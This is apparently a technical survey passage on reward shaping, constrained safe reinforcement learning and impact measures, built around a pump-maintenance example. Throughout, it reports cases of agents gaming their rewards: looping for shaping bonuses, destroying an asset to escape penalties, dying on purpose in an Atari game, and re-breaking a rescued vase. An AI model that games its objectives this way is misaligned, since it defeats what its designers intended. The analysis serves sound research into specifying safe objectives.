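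Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a numerical example of the problem. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back therefore total 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

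Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. In the bicycle example without discounting, shaping adds 3 for a move forward and subtracts 3 for a move back, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

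The theorem is that any policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. To see why, write out the discounted shaping rewards in order:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The γΦ(s1) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s1) that comes from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, all that remains is

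γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) write in *Calculus on MDPs* that the returns with and without shaping then differ only by a constant. That constant is −Φ(s0), which is the same for every policy because the agent doesn't choose its starting state. Shaping therefore leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged, including the order of the bad ones.

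Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward not based on a potential can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that knowing certain moves are impossible is usually not enough to make other forms safe. Potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition as long as, from any state, the agent might be able to choose between any two possible next states.

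An ordinary condition penalty doesn't have this form, so it has no such guarantee. This is deliberate, because the designer adds the penalty to change which policy scores best.

### The pump's condition as a potential

The pump's condition penalty is easy to turn into a potential. Let Φ be −0.5 for a neglected pump, −0.2 for a guarded one and 0 when there is no pump. The pump starts out unguarded, so Φ(s0) is −0.5 and every policy should collect 0.5 in shaping rewards. With γ = 0.95, it does:

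| Choice | Shaping, first step | Shaping, each later step | Discounted shaping total | Real costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guard | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Scrap | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |

Without the 0.5 that all three policies share, neglect totals 0, while guarding and scrapping each total −2, a tie that is a coincidence of the example's numbers. Weighting the potentials more heavily doesn't change the differences between these totals, because doubling every potential just gives each policy 1 instead of 0.5.

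The potential removes the original penalty's incentive to scrap the pump but adds no incentive to guard it. The agent therefore does best by neglecting the pump, as it would with no penalty.

A designer might try to deter scrapping by giving the state without a pump a very low potential, such as −10. Scrapping then brings a shaping reward of 0.95 × (−10) + 0.5 = −9 in the first step. But the agent remains at potential −10, so it receives 0.95 × (−10) + 10 = 0.5 at every later step. These later rewards have a discounted total of 9.5, which offsets the initial penalty and again leaves the agent with 0.5.

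Shaping is useful when the rest of the reward already makes guarding the pump the best choice, for example because the agent also earns enough from the water the pump delivers. The agent may take a long time to discover this by trial and error, and an immediate reward of 0.31 for starting to guard the pump could help it learn faster.

### Charging for changes in damage

A simpler penalty charges the agent for the plain change in damage from one step to the next. Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, used one for a simulated household robot that has to carry an object, such as a pot, across a room without moving anything else. They add up how far all the other objects are from where they started (not from where they would have been without the agent, as some impact measures do). If d is this total distance, the robot receives

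λ × (previous d − current d)

at each step. It loses reward when it pushes a toaster away and gets the reward back when it returns the toaster. Without discounting, everything cancels except the final distance, so the whole episode costs λ times the distance at the end. Ni and colleagues wanted this refund, because a robot sometimes has to move an object out of its way for a moment, and their trained agents did learn to put things back.

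The refund can reward the agent for destroying an object if a missing object's damage is recorded as zero. For example, the pump that was worth 10 when new and is now worth 6 has a damage of 4. If the agent scraps it and the recorded damage falls to zero, the agent receives 4, as it would for a perfect repair. After subtracting 2 for labour, it gains 2, whereas leaving the pump as it is earns nothing. The more worn the pump is, the more the agent gains by destroying it. If the formula instead assigns a destroyed pump its true damage of 10, the agent loses 6 plus the labour by scrapping it.

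Discounting makes the formula's structure clearer. On an endless task, if d0 is the starting damage and d1, d2 and so on are the later readings, the charges for plain change add up to a reward of

d0 − (1 − γ)(d1 + γd2 + γ²d3 + …)

The first part is a reward equal to the starting damage. The second part is the usual penalty on the level of damage, at 5% of its normal weight when γ = 0.95. The agent keeps the full reward only if all later readings are zero, and a missing pump that reads as zero ensures this permanently.

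To prevent refunds, a designer could penalize only increases in damage. Scrapping the worn pump then earns nothing, but it still avoids all future wear penalties. Suppose the pump loses another 0.2 in value at every step and nobody repairs it. It lasts 30 more steps, and the discounted penalties for its wear total 3.14. Scrapping it incurs only the labour penalty of 2, so scrapping scores better.

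This changes if the formula counts scrapping as the largest possible increase, from 4 to 10. The agent then loses 6 at once, plus labour. Without repairs, this removes the incentive to destroy the pump, because a pump worth 6 can't lose more than 6 through wear, and discounting makes later losses count for less. With repairs, the agent can be penalised for the same wear many times, so it can still lose less by destroying the pump, as in the earlier example of the repair crew.

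The opposite mistake is to reward improvements and ignore losses. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested such a bonus on agents that had to cross a small grid to a goal. An agent gained reward for each step that brought it closer and lost nothing for stepping away. The agents failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs, and the final policies looped in almost every episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth between two cells was worth about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. An agent rewarded only for reducing a pump's damage would likewise have a reason to break the pump and repair it. If a missing pump were recorded as having zero damage, scrapping the pump would also count as one large repair.

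### When removal ends the episode

So far the task has continued after the pump was gone, but many simulators end the episode when the agent loses the asset it was supposed to protect. The total shaping reward then still includes the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), which depends on the agent's actions because they determine the final state.

Grześ (2017) shows with a small example in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* how shaping can reverse an agent's preference. The agent chooses between two goals, and either choice ends the episode. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0. Without shaping, the second goal is better. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

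Setting the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode fixes the problem, and the two goals are again worth 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but then the potentials of the states just before the goals cause the same problem. Ng and colleagues had left the shaping reward undefined for moves out of a goal state, which doesn't help either, because Grześ's problem arises on the move into the goal state.

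The rule also applies when an episode stops at a time limit. The last state's potential must then count as zero, although the same state can keep its usual potential when an agent passes through it in the middle of another episode.

Suppose that scrapping the pump ends the episode and that the designer has kept the potential of −10 for the state without a pump. The agent loses 9, and the episode ends before it receives the later rewards that would offset this loss, so its total reward is lower. Ni and colleagues' penalty works for the same reason, since the objects' final positions keep their potential. A designer can deliberately use a non-zero final potential this way, but it is then an ordinary penalty and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

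Even when the final potential is zero, shaping can affect training. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, a line of lava with a single opening crosses the grid, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of zero. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Because lava also ends the episode, its potential has to be 0 too.

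Halfway to the goal, by straight-line distance, a step into the lava brings a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal brings about 0.12. Over a whole episode, an agent that dies and one that succeeds collect the same discounted shaping total, so dying is never the better policy. But a beginner learns from individual steps, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would cause more deaths early in training. These are the shares of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps, for agents that could see a small square of cells around them:

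| Shaping | 7×7 cells visible | 5×5 cells visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest path around obstacles | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line distance | 53.3% | 58.2% |

The death rates rose as predicted, but the zero potential in the lava probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Shortest-path and straight-line shaping both have that zero potential, yet deaths rose much less with shortest-path shaping. Straight-line shaping also rewards an agent for walking directly at the lava when the goal is on the other side. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat these death rates, from 10 runs in each condition, as exploratory. The early deaths didn't always harm the final result. Agents with shortest-path shaping learned the lava task faster than agents without shaping.

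The pump's potential has the same weakness. It gives a shaping reward of 0.5 for scrapping the pump, but only 0.31 for starting to guard it. The high cost of scrapping hides this in the example, but if scrapping cost almost nothing, the first experiences of an untrained agent would favour it. The designer can avoid the problem by making the potential measure the pump's worth rather than its faults, which here means adding 1 to the potential of both states that contain a pump and leaving the state without one at zero. The shaping reward for the first step is then 0.26 for guarding, −0.025 for neglect and −0.5 for scrapping, and the discounted totals are still equal.

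Such a shift has a drawback when the task can end well or badly. Reaching the goal also takes the agent to a potential of zero, so the shift makes success look less rewarding. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a shift on a task without lava, where some agents had got stuck in loops. With the shift, 2 of 10 runs still never learned.

### Why steady penalties favour early endings

Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless on a task that never ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c is equivalent to shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. For example, a penalty of 1 per step at γ = 0.95 corresponds to a potential of 20 in every state.

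If episodes can end, the final potential must be zero, so correct shaping subtracts 20 at the last step, which equals the discounted total of a penalty of 1 per step forever. A designer who only subtracts 1 from every reward leaves out this final penalty, and the agent can gain by finishing early. Müller and Kudenko note that earlier work on constant shifts had overlooked this.

The pump shows how much depends on the ending. Here the designer adds 0.5 to the reward at every step, in the hope of making the numbers less negative:

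| Choice | Original return | 0.5 added, task continues after scrapping | 0.5 added, scrapping ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard | −6 | 4 | 4 |
| Scrap | −2 | 8 | −1.5 |

If the task continues after scrapping, every policy gains 10 from the constant and scrapping still ranks first. If scrapping ends the episode, the agent receives the constant only while it has a pump. This rewards keeping the pump, so guarding ranks first.

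Ending an episode can also undo the effect of a carefully chosen missing-asset value. A penalty of 0.2 per step for a missing pump made scrapping tie with guarding at −6. But if the episode ends when the pump goes, the agent receives that penalty only once. Scrapping then totals −2.2 and is again the best choice. To restore the tie, the designer would have to apply the whole discounted penalty, 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4, at the final step.

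Müller and Kudenko ran into a related problem. Their agents had to find the goal in a square grid, lost 1 at every step and had at most 250 steps per episode. To cancel the constant loss, Müller and Kudenko shifted the potentials far below zero. The potential then jumped to zero whenever an episode ended, even if the agent had only run out of time. Some agents got stuck returning to a spot where a previous episode had timed out, because arriving there had once brought a large reward. In each run, the agent either learned very quickly or didn't learn at all within the training period. The problem didn't seem to occur in two further tests with neural networks.

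Researchers in imitation learning had encountered the same bias years earlier. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined methods in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second program, the discriminator, scores how much each action looks like the expert's, and the agent's reward depends on that score. One common formula makes the rewards always positive, and another makes them always negative. In both cases, the state after the end of an episode implicitly gets zero reward, so the positive formula rewards survival and the negative one rewards ending quickly, whatever the expert did.

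To show how strong this effect is, Kostrikov and colleagues stopped the discriminator from learning, so that it scored every action 0.5. The positive formula then gave the agent a fixed reward for each step it survived. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without learning anything from the expert. The same formula failed completely on tasks in which a robot arm had to finish as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations, because the agent earned more reward by taking longer.

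A third formula can produce positive or negative rewards. Early in training, the rewards are mostly negative because the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly ended episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert. A designer could therefore create this incentive without writing a negative reward by hand.

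Ni and colleagues' household robot also learned to stop early, although its penalty was not steady. An untrained robot is likely to knock other objects over when it tries to pick one up, but it can avoid disturbing anything by ending the episode at once. Agents trained with the penalty from the start completed only 18.0% of the tasks, and many learned to end the episode without reaching the goal. Ni and colleagues think the penalty discouraged them from exploring. Agents that trained on the task first and had the penalty added later completed 80.1%. The reward in that later stage was the same, so the difference here came from the order of training.

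Agents sometimes end a life to gain reward rather than to escape a penalty. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player earns points while running from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that die on purpose at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they earn more than on the second. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a very large penalty for dying on the first level. At random times, these agents still got stuck in a policy of dying quickly, which brought them large negative rewards. A learning agent may therefore choose destruction even when the penalty makes it the choice that earns the least reward.

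### How designers handle endings now

Requiring zero potential at the end of an episode is now standard. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only condition for the guarantee to hold in episodes of finite length.

For other rewards, the designer can give the ending a value of its own. Kostrikov and colleagues add a state that the agent enters after each episode and learn a reward for it from the expert's recordings. Ending can then score well if the expert's episodes end in success, while falling over can score badly if the expert never does it. For an asset, this means learning the missing-asset value from examples that show what the designer thinks of a missing asset, which records of routine maintenance may not contain. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes a practical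 drawback, that someone has to modify each environment to include the extra state.

Another approach is to stop the episode without treating the stop as an ending. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) concerns agents that an expert can interrupt with an emergency stop. When the program recorded each stop as a true ending, agents lost all the reward they could have earned afterwards. They learned to avoid interventions even though the extra reward was always zero, and their success rate collapsed. The remedy was to record the stop as a truncation, meaning the episode stops but the learning algorithm still counts the estimated value of the next state.

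Truncation would help with the pump only if the agent's estimate of the next state's value is sound. After an emergency stop, the next state is usually one that the agent also meets in ordinary operation, so its estimate is based on experience. But if every episode stops as soon as the pump is gone, the agent never experiences a plant without a pump. Its estimate for that state could then be anything, so the designer would do better to set the value directly.

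Language models now write some reward functions, which brings back old problems with reward shaping. The rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) are not potential-based, so they are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Bonuses given at every step cause the most trouble because they can lead an agent to delay finishing its task.

Designers still set the wrong rewards for ending an episode. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model that creates an image, checks it, and then either edits it or declares it done. In the better version, the model lost 0.5 for declaring a wrong image done and gained nothing extra for stopping on a correct one, so stopping had a negative expected reward unless the model was certain the image was correct. In the other version, it also earned a bonus for stopping on a correct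 image and lost 0.5 for editing one, so stopping broke even at 50% confidence. The model stopped on images it could still have repaired, and accuracy fell from 82 to 79. Of its 116 final failures, 112 were wrong images that it had declared done. The comparison used only one random seed, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a lower threshold for stopping would be expected to produce this pattern of failures.

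## Constraints in safe reinforcement learning

A designer can cap total harm instead of subtracting it from the reward. The agent then earns as much reward as it can while staying within the cap. The designer no longer has to choose the weight λ, but if a missing pump counts as harmless, the agent can still stay within the cap by scrapping the pump, and may have no other way to do so if the cap is low.

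### Budgets and the Lagrangian method

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function, which gives every step a harm score c, and a limit d. "Cost" here means only this score, so the labour of guarding or scrapping the pump stays in the reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

expected value of (c1 + γc2 + γ²c3 + …) ≤ d

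*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of simulated robot tasks, describes this limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted in the field.

The usual way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty. The algorithm trains the agent on

reward − λ × cost

and adjusts λ during training. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ tends to rise while the agent is over the limit and fall while it is under. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) changes λ slowly so that the policy has time to adapt to each value. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), with unlimited data the method reaches the best policy that the limit allows.

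Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for constraints in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the Safety Gym benchmark. They argue that nobody can work out in advance which fixed penalty weight λ gives the desired level of safety. If λ is too low, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. On 18 tasks, they compared a standard algorithm that ignored costs with a Lagrangian version of it. The Lagrangian version exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as the standard one, but earned 24% as much reward.

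The method can enforce a cost function quite well, but the cost function may still be wrong. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move this problem from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do with rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting people should carry over from one task to the next. That is reasonable, but a learned cost function also has to assign some value to a missing pump.

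### The pump under a budget

Suppose the designer uses the pump's condition penalty as the cost and sets a limit of 5. The reward now includes only labour, which is 0.1 per step for guarding and 2 for scrapping. The only change in the last column of the table is that a missing pump has a cost of 0.5 per step, the same as a neglected one.

| Policy | Return | Cost if a missing pump is free | Cost if a missing pump is charged |
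|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect forever | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Guard forever | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Guard for 35 steps, then neglect | −1.67 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Scrap at once | −2 | 0 | 10 |
| Neglect for 13 steps, then scrap | −1.03 | 4.9 | 10 |

If a missing pump adds no cost, the agent does best to neglect the pump for 13 steps and then scrap it. A fourteenth step of neglect would bring the cost to 5.1, which is over budget. By choosing at random between 13 and 14 steps, the agent can use the whole budget and get a return of −1. If it keeps the pump, its best return is about −1.67, which it gets by guarding the pump until later neglect is discounted enough to fit the budget.

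The Lagrangian method doesn't help here. At λ = 0.2, neglecting and scrapping the pump both score −2, and guarding it scores −2.8. Below that value the agent neglects the pump, so the cost is 10 and λ rises. Above it the agent scraps the pump at once, so the cost is 0 and λ falls. Training could swing between the two without the agent ever learning to guard. Swings in cost occur in practice. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) found that in *HASARD*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom, constantly adjusting λ kept agents from meeting the limit consistently.

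Tightening the limit to 3 as a precaution makes things worse. Guarding forever has a cost of 4, so the limit rules out every policy that is certain to keep the pump. However valuable the pump is, the agent could guard it for 27 steps but would then have to scrap it.

A constraint with a looser limit does have an advantage over a fixed penalty. Under the original penalty, guarding the pump was better than scrapping it only if the agent earned more than 0.2 per step for water. With a limit of 5, the agent keeps the pump if it earns more than about 0.07, because the risk that remains under guarding is within the limit and no longer reduces its reward.

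Assigning a cost to a missing pump removes the loophole. Scrapping then incurs a cost of 10 no matter when the agent does it, which is no better than neglect, and it also takes labour. In this example, any cost above 0.2 per step would be enough. If scrapping took only 1 unit of labour, the designer would need at least 0.35. Setting the cost at the level of the worst condition, here 0.5, works however little labour scrapping takes, because neglecting the pump gives the same cost without the labour.

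The charge also reveals a limit that no careful agent can meet. The analysis in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) assumes that at least one policy meets every constraint with some margin. When the limit is 3 and a missing pump adds nothing to the cost, scrapping is such a policy, so the assumption holds and the designer gets no warning. When a missing pump adds 0.5 to the cost, the lowest possible cost is 4 and the assumption fails.

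### What the benchmarks count as harm

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot crosses a cluttered arena to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Some obstacles are hazards, circles on the floor that the robot should not enter. Others are vases, light blocks that represent fragile objects. By default, the robot gets a cost of 1 for each step when it does something unsafe.

A vase in Safety Gym never breaks, but the robot can push it away. The default settings in *engine.py*, the program that builds the arenas, assign a cost to touching a vase and to making it move. They also include a cost for each metre a vase has been displaced, but they multiply it by zero. A robot that pushes a vase into a corner therefore incurs costs while it pushes and none afterwards.

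This gives the robot little reason to get rid of vases, because a vase left alone incurs no penalty, whereas the pump incurs one at every step even when the agent looks after it. Pushing a vase aside could benefit the robot only if the vase stood on a route it used repeatedly, but the goal moves each time the robot reaches it. If the displacement penalty were turned on, a displaced vase would incur a penalty at every step, and the designer of a breakable version would have to decide how much displacement to assign to a shattered vase.

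*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark and kept these objects. The robot can't move a hazard, and the cost depends on how far the robot is from the hazard's centre. Each kind of object has its own code for calculating cost. This design would be risky for breakable objects. If a programmer added vases that shatter and deleted the broken ones from the scene, their costs would disappear too.

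The newer CRAX tasks give an agent even less to destroy. Tomilin and colleagues use five types of cost, which penalize the robot for entering hazards or hitting obstacles, moving too fast, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb, and leaving a permitted area. All five concern the robot's own body or position.

HASARD is different because agents can kill the creatures they are supposed to spare. In its Collateral Damage task, the agent fires rockets at distant enemies while neutral creatures wander nearby. Each neutral creature killed adds 1 to the cost, and a new one appears immediately, so killing them never makes the area safer to fire into.

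Without that replacement rule, an agent in the easiest level could kill all four neutral creatures for a total cost of 4 and fire freely for the rest of the episode. In the actual tests, which did replace them, the agent trained with the Lagrangian method killed 5.6 per episode on average, and the one that ignored costs killed 41. Killing all four without replacements would therefore have incurred a lower cost than the constrained agent did, so an agent that could kill them all early would have good reason to do so.

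In another HASARD task, the agent earns reward only for blowing up barrels, and killing a neutral creature adds to the cost. The agent can still benefit from killing, because some neutral creatures carry weapons that destroy barrels faster than the agent's pistol, and it can take a weapon from a dead creature. Tomilin and colleagues call this a possible "sacrificial strategy". The agent would use part of its cost budget to gain task reward, which is an ordinary trade-off that the constraint allows.

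HASARD also has a good example of a missing-asset value. In a task set among lava, the agent starts with 1,000 health points, and the cost is the health it loses. In a stricter version, touching lava removes all the agent's remaining health and ends the episode. The cost then equals all the health the agent had left, so dying early produces the highest cost.

### Averages, bad luck and single steps

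A limit on expected cost allows an agent to choose at random between high-cost and low-cost behaviour. It could neglect the pump forever in half of all runs and scrap it at once in the other half. Its average cost would be 5, although half of the runs would have a cost of 10. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, several of which would forbid this.

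One option is to limit the probability of harm (a chance constraint). Another is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, a measure called conditional value at risk. A designer can also require every single run to stay within the budget, or every single step to stay below a threshold. This is how they apply to the pump if a missing pump is free:

| Rule | Guard forever | Gamble | Neglect for 13 steps, then scrap | Scrap at once |
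|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total at most 5 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Average of the worst 10% of runs at most 5 | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Total at most 5 in 90% of runs | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Total at most 5 in every run | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| At most 0.3 at every step | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

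Every rule allows the agent to scrap the pump immediately, because the cost is then certain to be zero at every step. Stricter rules exclude more of the policies that keep the pump. If the limit per step were 0.1, guarding the pump would exceed it too, and scrapping would be the only option left.

Constraints on risk become useful once the cost function treats the loss of the pump as harm, because losing an asset is often unlikely but very bad, and an average can hide that. They are also harder to work with, because the Lagrangian method generally gives only an approximate answer for them, although *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) proves that one version is exact under certain conditions.

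Chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so researchers often replace them with a limit on an expected total. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a run of T + 1 steps in which the chance of ever being unsafe must not exceed δ. It assigns a penalty of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe step, and requires the expected total penalty to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to at most δ. The chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number, so the original constraint also holds.

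This substitute is much stricter than the original if a loss is permanent. In a run of 100 steps with δ = 5%, a pump lost halfway through would be missing for 50 steps. To keep the expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.05, the agent must limit the chance of that loss to 0.1%, whereas the original rule would accept 5%. A designer may welcome the extra caution if the pump is irreplaceable, but it can also make the constraint impossible to meet.

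Another kind of rule requires every mistake to be reversible. It would forbid scrapping the pump, but Ray and colleagues object that it would also forbid irreversible acts that people want, such as dismantling the old tank of solvent.

### Requiring the asset to exist

The designer can write the constraint in one of two ways:

- if the pump exists, it is sound
- the pump exists and is sound.

A constraint can be defined by a list of unsafe states. Suppose two constraints both list "pump present but unsound", but only the second lists "no pump". An agent can satisfy the first constraint by scrapping the pump, which is another case of vacuous satisfaction.

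The second rule can be awkward to express in software. In MASA, a library for safe reinforcement learning, a cost function computes a number from the labels that are true in the current state and keeps no record of earlier states. If a pump is destroyed, a label such as "pump leaking" disappears with it. The designer therefore needs a "pump missing" label, which the program can compute only if it has a fixed list of the pumps that should be there. Alternatively, the constraint itself can keep track of the pumps, since constraints in MASA can store counters and other records.

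Ending an episode also must not let the agent avoid the charge for a missing pump. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) trains a robot in episodes that stop if it falls over. It counts the fall only at the final step and constrains the probability of ending that way to zero. This works because a single fall violates the constraint. If the constraint instead limits the total charge, the final step must include the full discounted charge, which is 10 for the pump, just as it must for a penalty in the reward.

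Some recent methods learn the cost function instead of having the designer write it. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) combines recorded data that contains no unsafe examples with a description of the safety rule in ordinary language. A well-run plant's records would be like this, and none would show a missing pump, so the description would have to rule out removing the pumps. "Never run a pump in poor condition" permits an empty pump room, but "keep all ten pumps installed and in good condition" doesn't.

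Other methods learn costs from people's comparisons of different behaviours. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) found that the standard statistical model for this can underestimate the average cost so badly that an agent seems to be within the limit when it isn't. This is because the model spreads its estimates evenly around the middle, while real costs can include rare, very large values. Destroying an asset is likely to be one of these costs. The paper's own model allows for more extreme values and estimates the average better.

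Even a correct penalty doesn't help if the agent can't learn from it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) studies agents that train inside a learned model of their environment. The measured costs determine λ, but the policy learns from the costs the model predicts. If the model fails to predict the cost of an unsafe action, λ can grow without limit while the policy stays unsafe, as the paper shows with a one-step example.

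The same thing would happen with the pump. Suppose that scrapping it has a true cost of 10 but a predicted cost of 0. As λ rises from zero, the agent switches from neglecting the pump to scrapping it. The measured cost is still 10, so λ keeps rising. This increases the predicted penalty for guarding the pump, which has a predicted cost of 4, but leaves the predicted penalty for scrapping it at zero. The algorithm's attempts to enforce the constraint therefore strengthen the agent's preference for breaking it.

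### Assets that will fail anyway

The agent can't always meet a constraint that requires the pump to exist, because some pumps will break down whatever it does. Suppose a guarded pump lasts N steps, after which its absence adds a cost of 0.5 per step. Guarding it to the end then has a total discounted cost of 4 + 6γ^N. With γ = 0.95 and a cost limit of 5, the agent can meet the constraint only if the pump lasts at least 35 steps.

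Rules about probability have the same problem. If a well-guarded pump has a 1% chance of failing at each step, the chance of losing it is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. A 10% limit on that chance is therefore reasonable over 10 steps but impossible to meet over 100. A rule that the pump must exist at every step with certainty is impossible to meet over either period.

When no policy can meet a constraint, the Lagrangian method's multiplier λ doesn't converge. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which gives each state its own λ, proves that λ goes to infinity in states from which the agent can't satisfy the limit. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one constraint went unmet for a long time, and its λ kept growing until the agent's estimates of future reward became useless and its performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers prevented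 the collapse.

In the pump example, guarding has the lowest cost once a missing pump incurs one, so a very large λ would at least encourage the right behavior. But the agent would then optimize almost nothing except that cost. If it also had a healthy pump to look after, it might give up a lot there to gain a few more steps from the failing one.

It helps to separate assets that have failed from those that are certain to fail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) divides states into safe states, failures and dead ends, from which failure is unavoidable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot that has jumped too hard. Once in the air, it cannot prevent the violation, so it has to control its speed before it leaves the ground. For a pump, the equivalent would be to hold the agent responsible for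 letting the shaft crack, because by the time the pump stops it is too late to prevent the failure.

The agent still needs an incentive to protect a pump that is already in a dead end. If the pump will fail in 10 steps, guarding it until then incurs a total cost of 7.6, while scrapping it now incurs 10. Both exceed the limit of 5, but guarding is still better because its total is lower. A rule that the pump must survive the run doesn't distinguish between the two choices, because the agent breaks it either way.

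The designer could make the constraint achievable by raising the limit to 7.6. That limit suits a pump with 10 steps left, but an agent with a durable pump could meet it while guarding the pump in only 40% of runs and leaving it alone in the rest. No single limit suits both pumps, so the designer would need to know how long each one should last.

Another possible fix, ending the cost once a pump has failed naturally, brings back the original fault for any pump that fails when neglected. The fragile pump, for example, breaks down after 17 steps of neglect. If that breakdown counted as natural and the cost then stopped, the total cost of neglect would be 5.8. With a limit of 6, the agent could do nothing, lose the pump and get a return of 0, the best possible. To prevent this, the designer has to distinguish a pump that wore out despite good care from one that the agent allowed to fail, and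 the pump's absence alone does not show which happened.

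## Penalties for changing the environment

An impact measure penalizes an agent for how much it has changed the world relative to a reference state. Destroying a pump is usually a large change, so the agent loses reward for it even if the designer never named the pump as an asset. But with one common choice of reference state, agents learned to rescue a vase, collect the reward for the rescue, and then put the vase back where it would break.

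### Baselines and deviation measures

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact measure into two choices. The baseline is the state with which the program compares the actual state, and the deviation measure is the formula for the distance between the two. At every step the agent receives

task reward − λ × d(actual state; baseline state)

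where d is the deviation and λ is its weight. There are three common baselines:

- the starting state, which is how the world was when the agent began
- the inaction baseline, which is how the world would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start
- the stepwise inaction baseline, which is how the world would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

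Two of the usual deviation measures depend on which states the agent can still get to. If the fastest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = γ_r^N

or the expected value of this if chance plays a part. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The discount factor γ_r is separate from the one for rewards. If it is 1, reachability is undiscounted, and every state that the agent can get to counts as 1 however far away it is. If it is below 1, reachability also falls with distance.

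Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

d = 1 − R(actual; baseline)

Relative reachability goes through all possible states s and averages how much reachability each has lost:

d = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The "max" means that only losses count. A variant uses the absolute difference, so that gains count too.

Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of reward functions, which stand for goals that someone might later give the agent. If V_i(x) is the highest return on the i-th goal from state x, then

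d = average over i of |V_i(baseline) − V_i(actual)|

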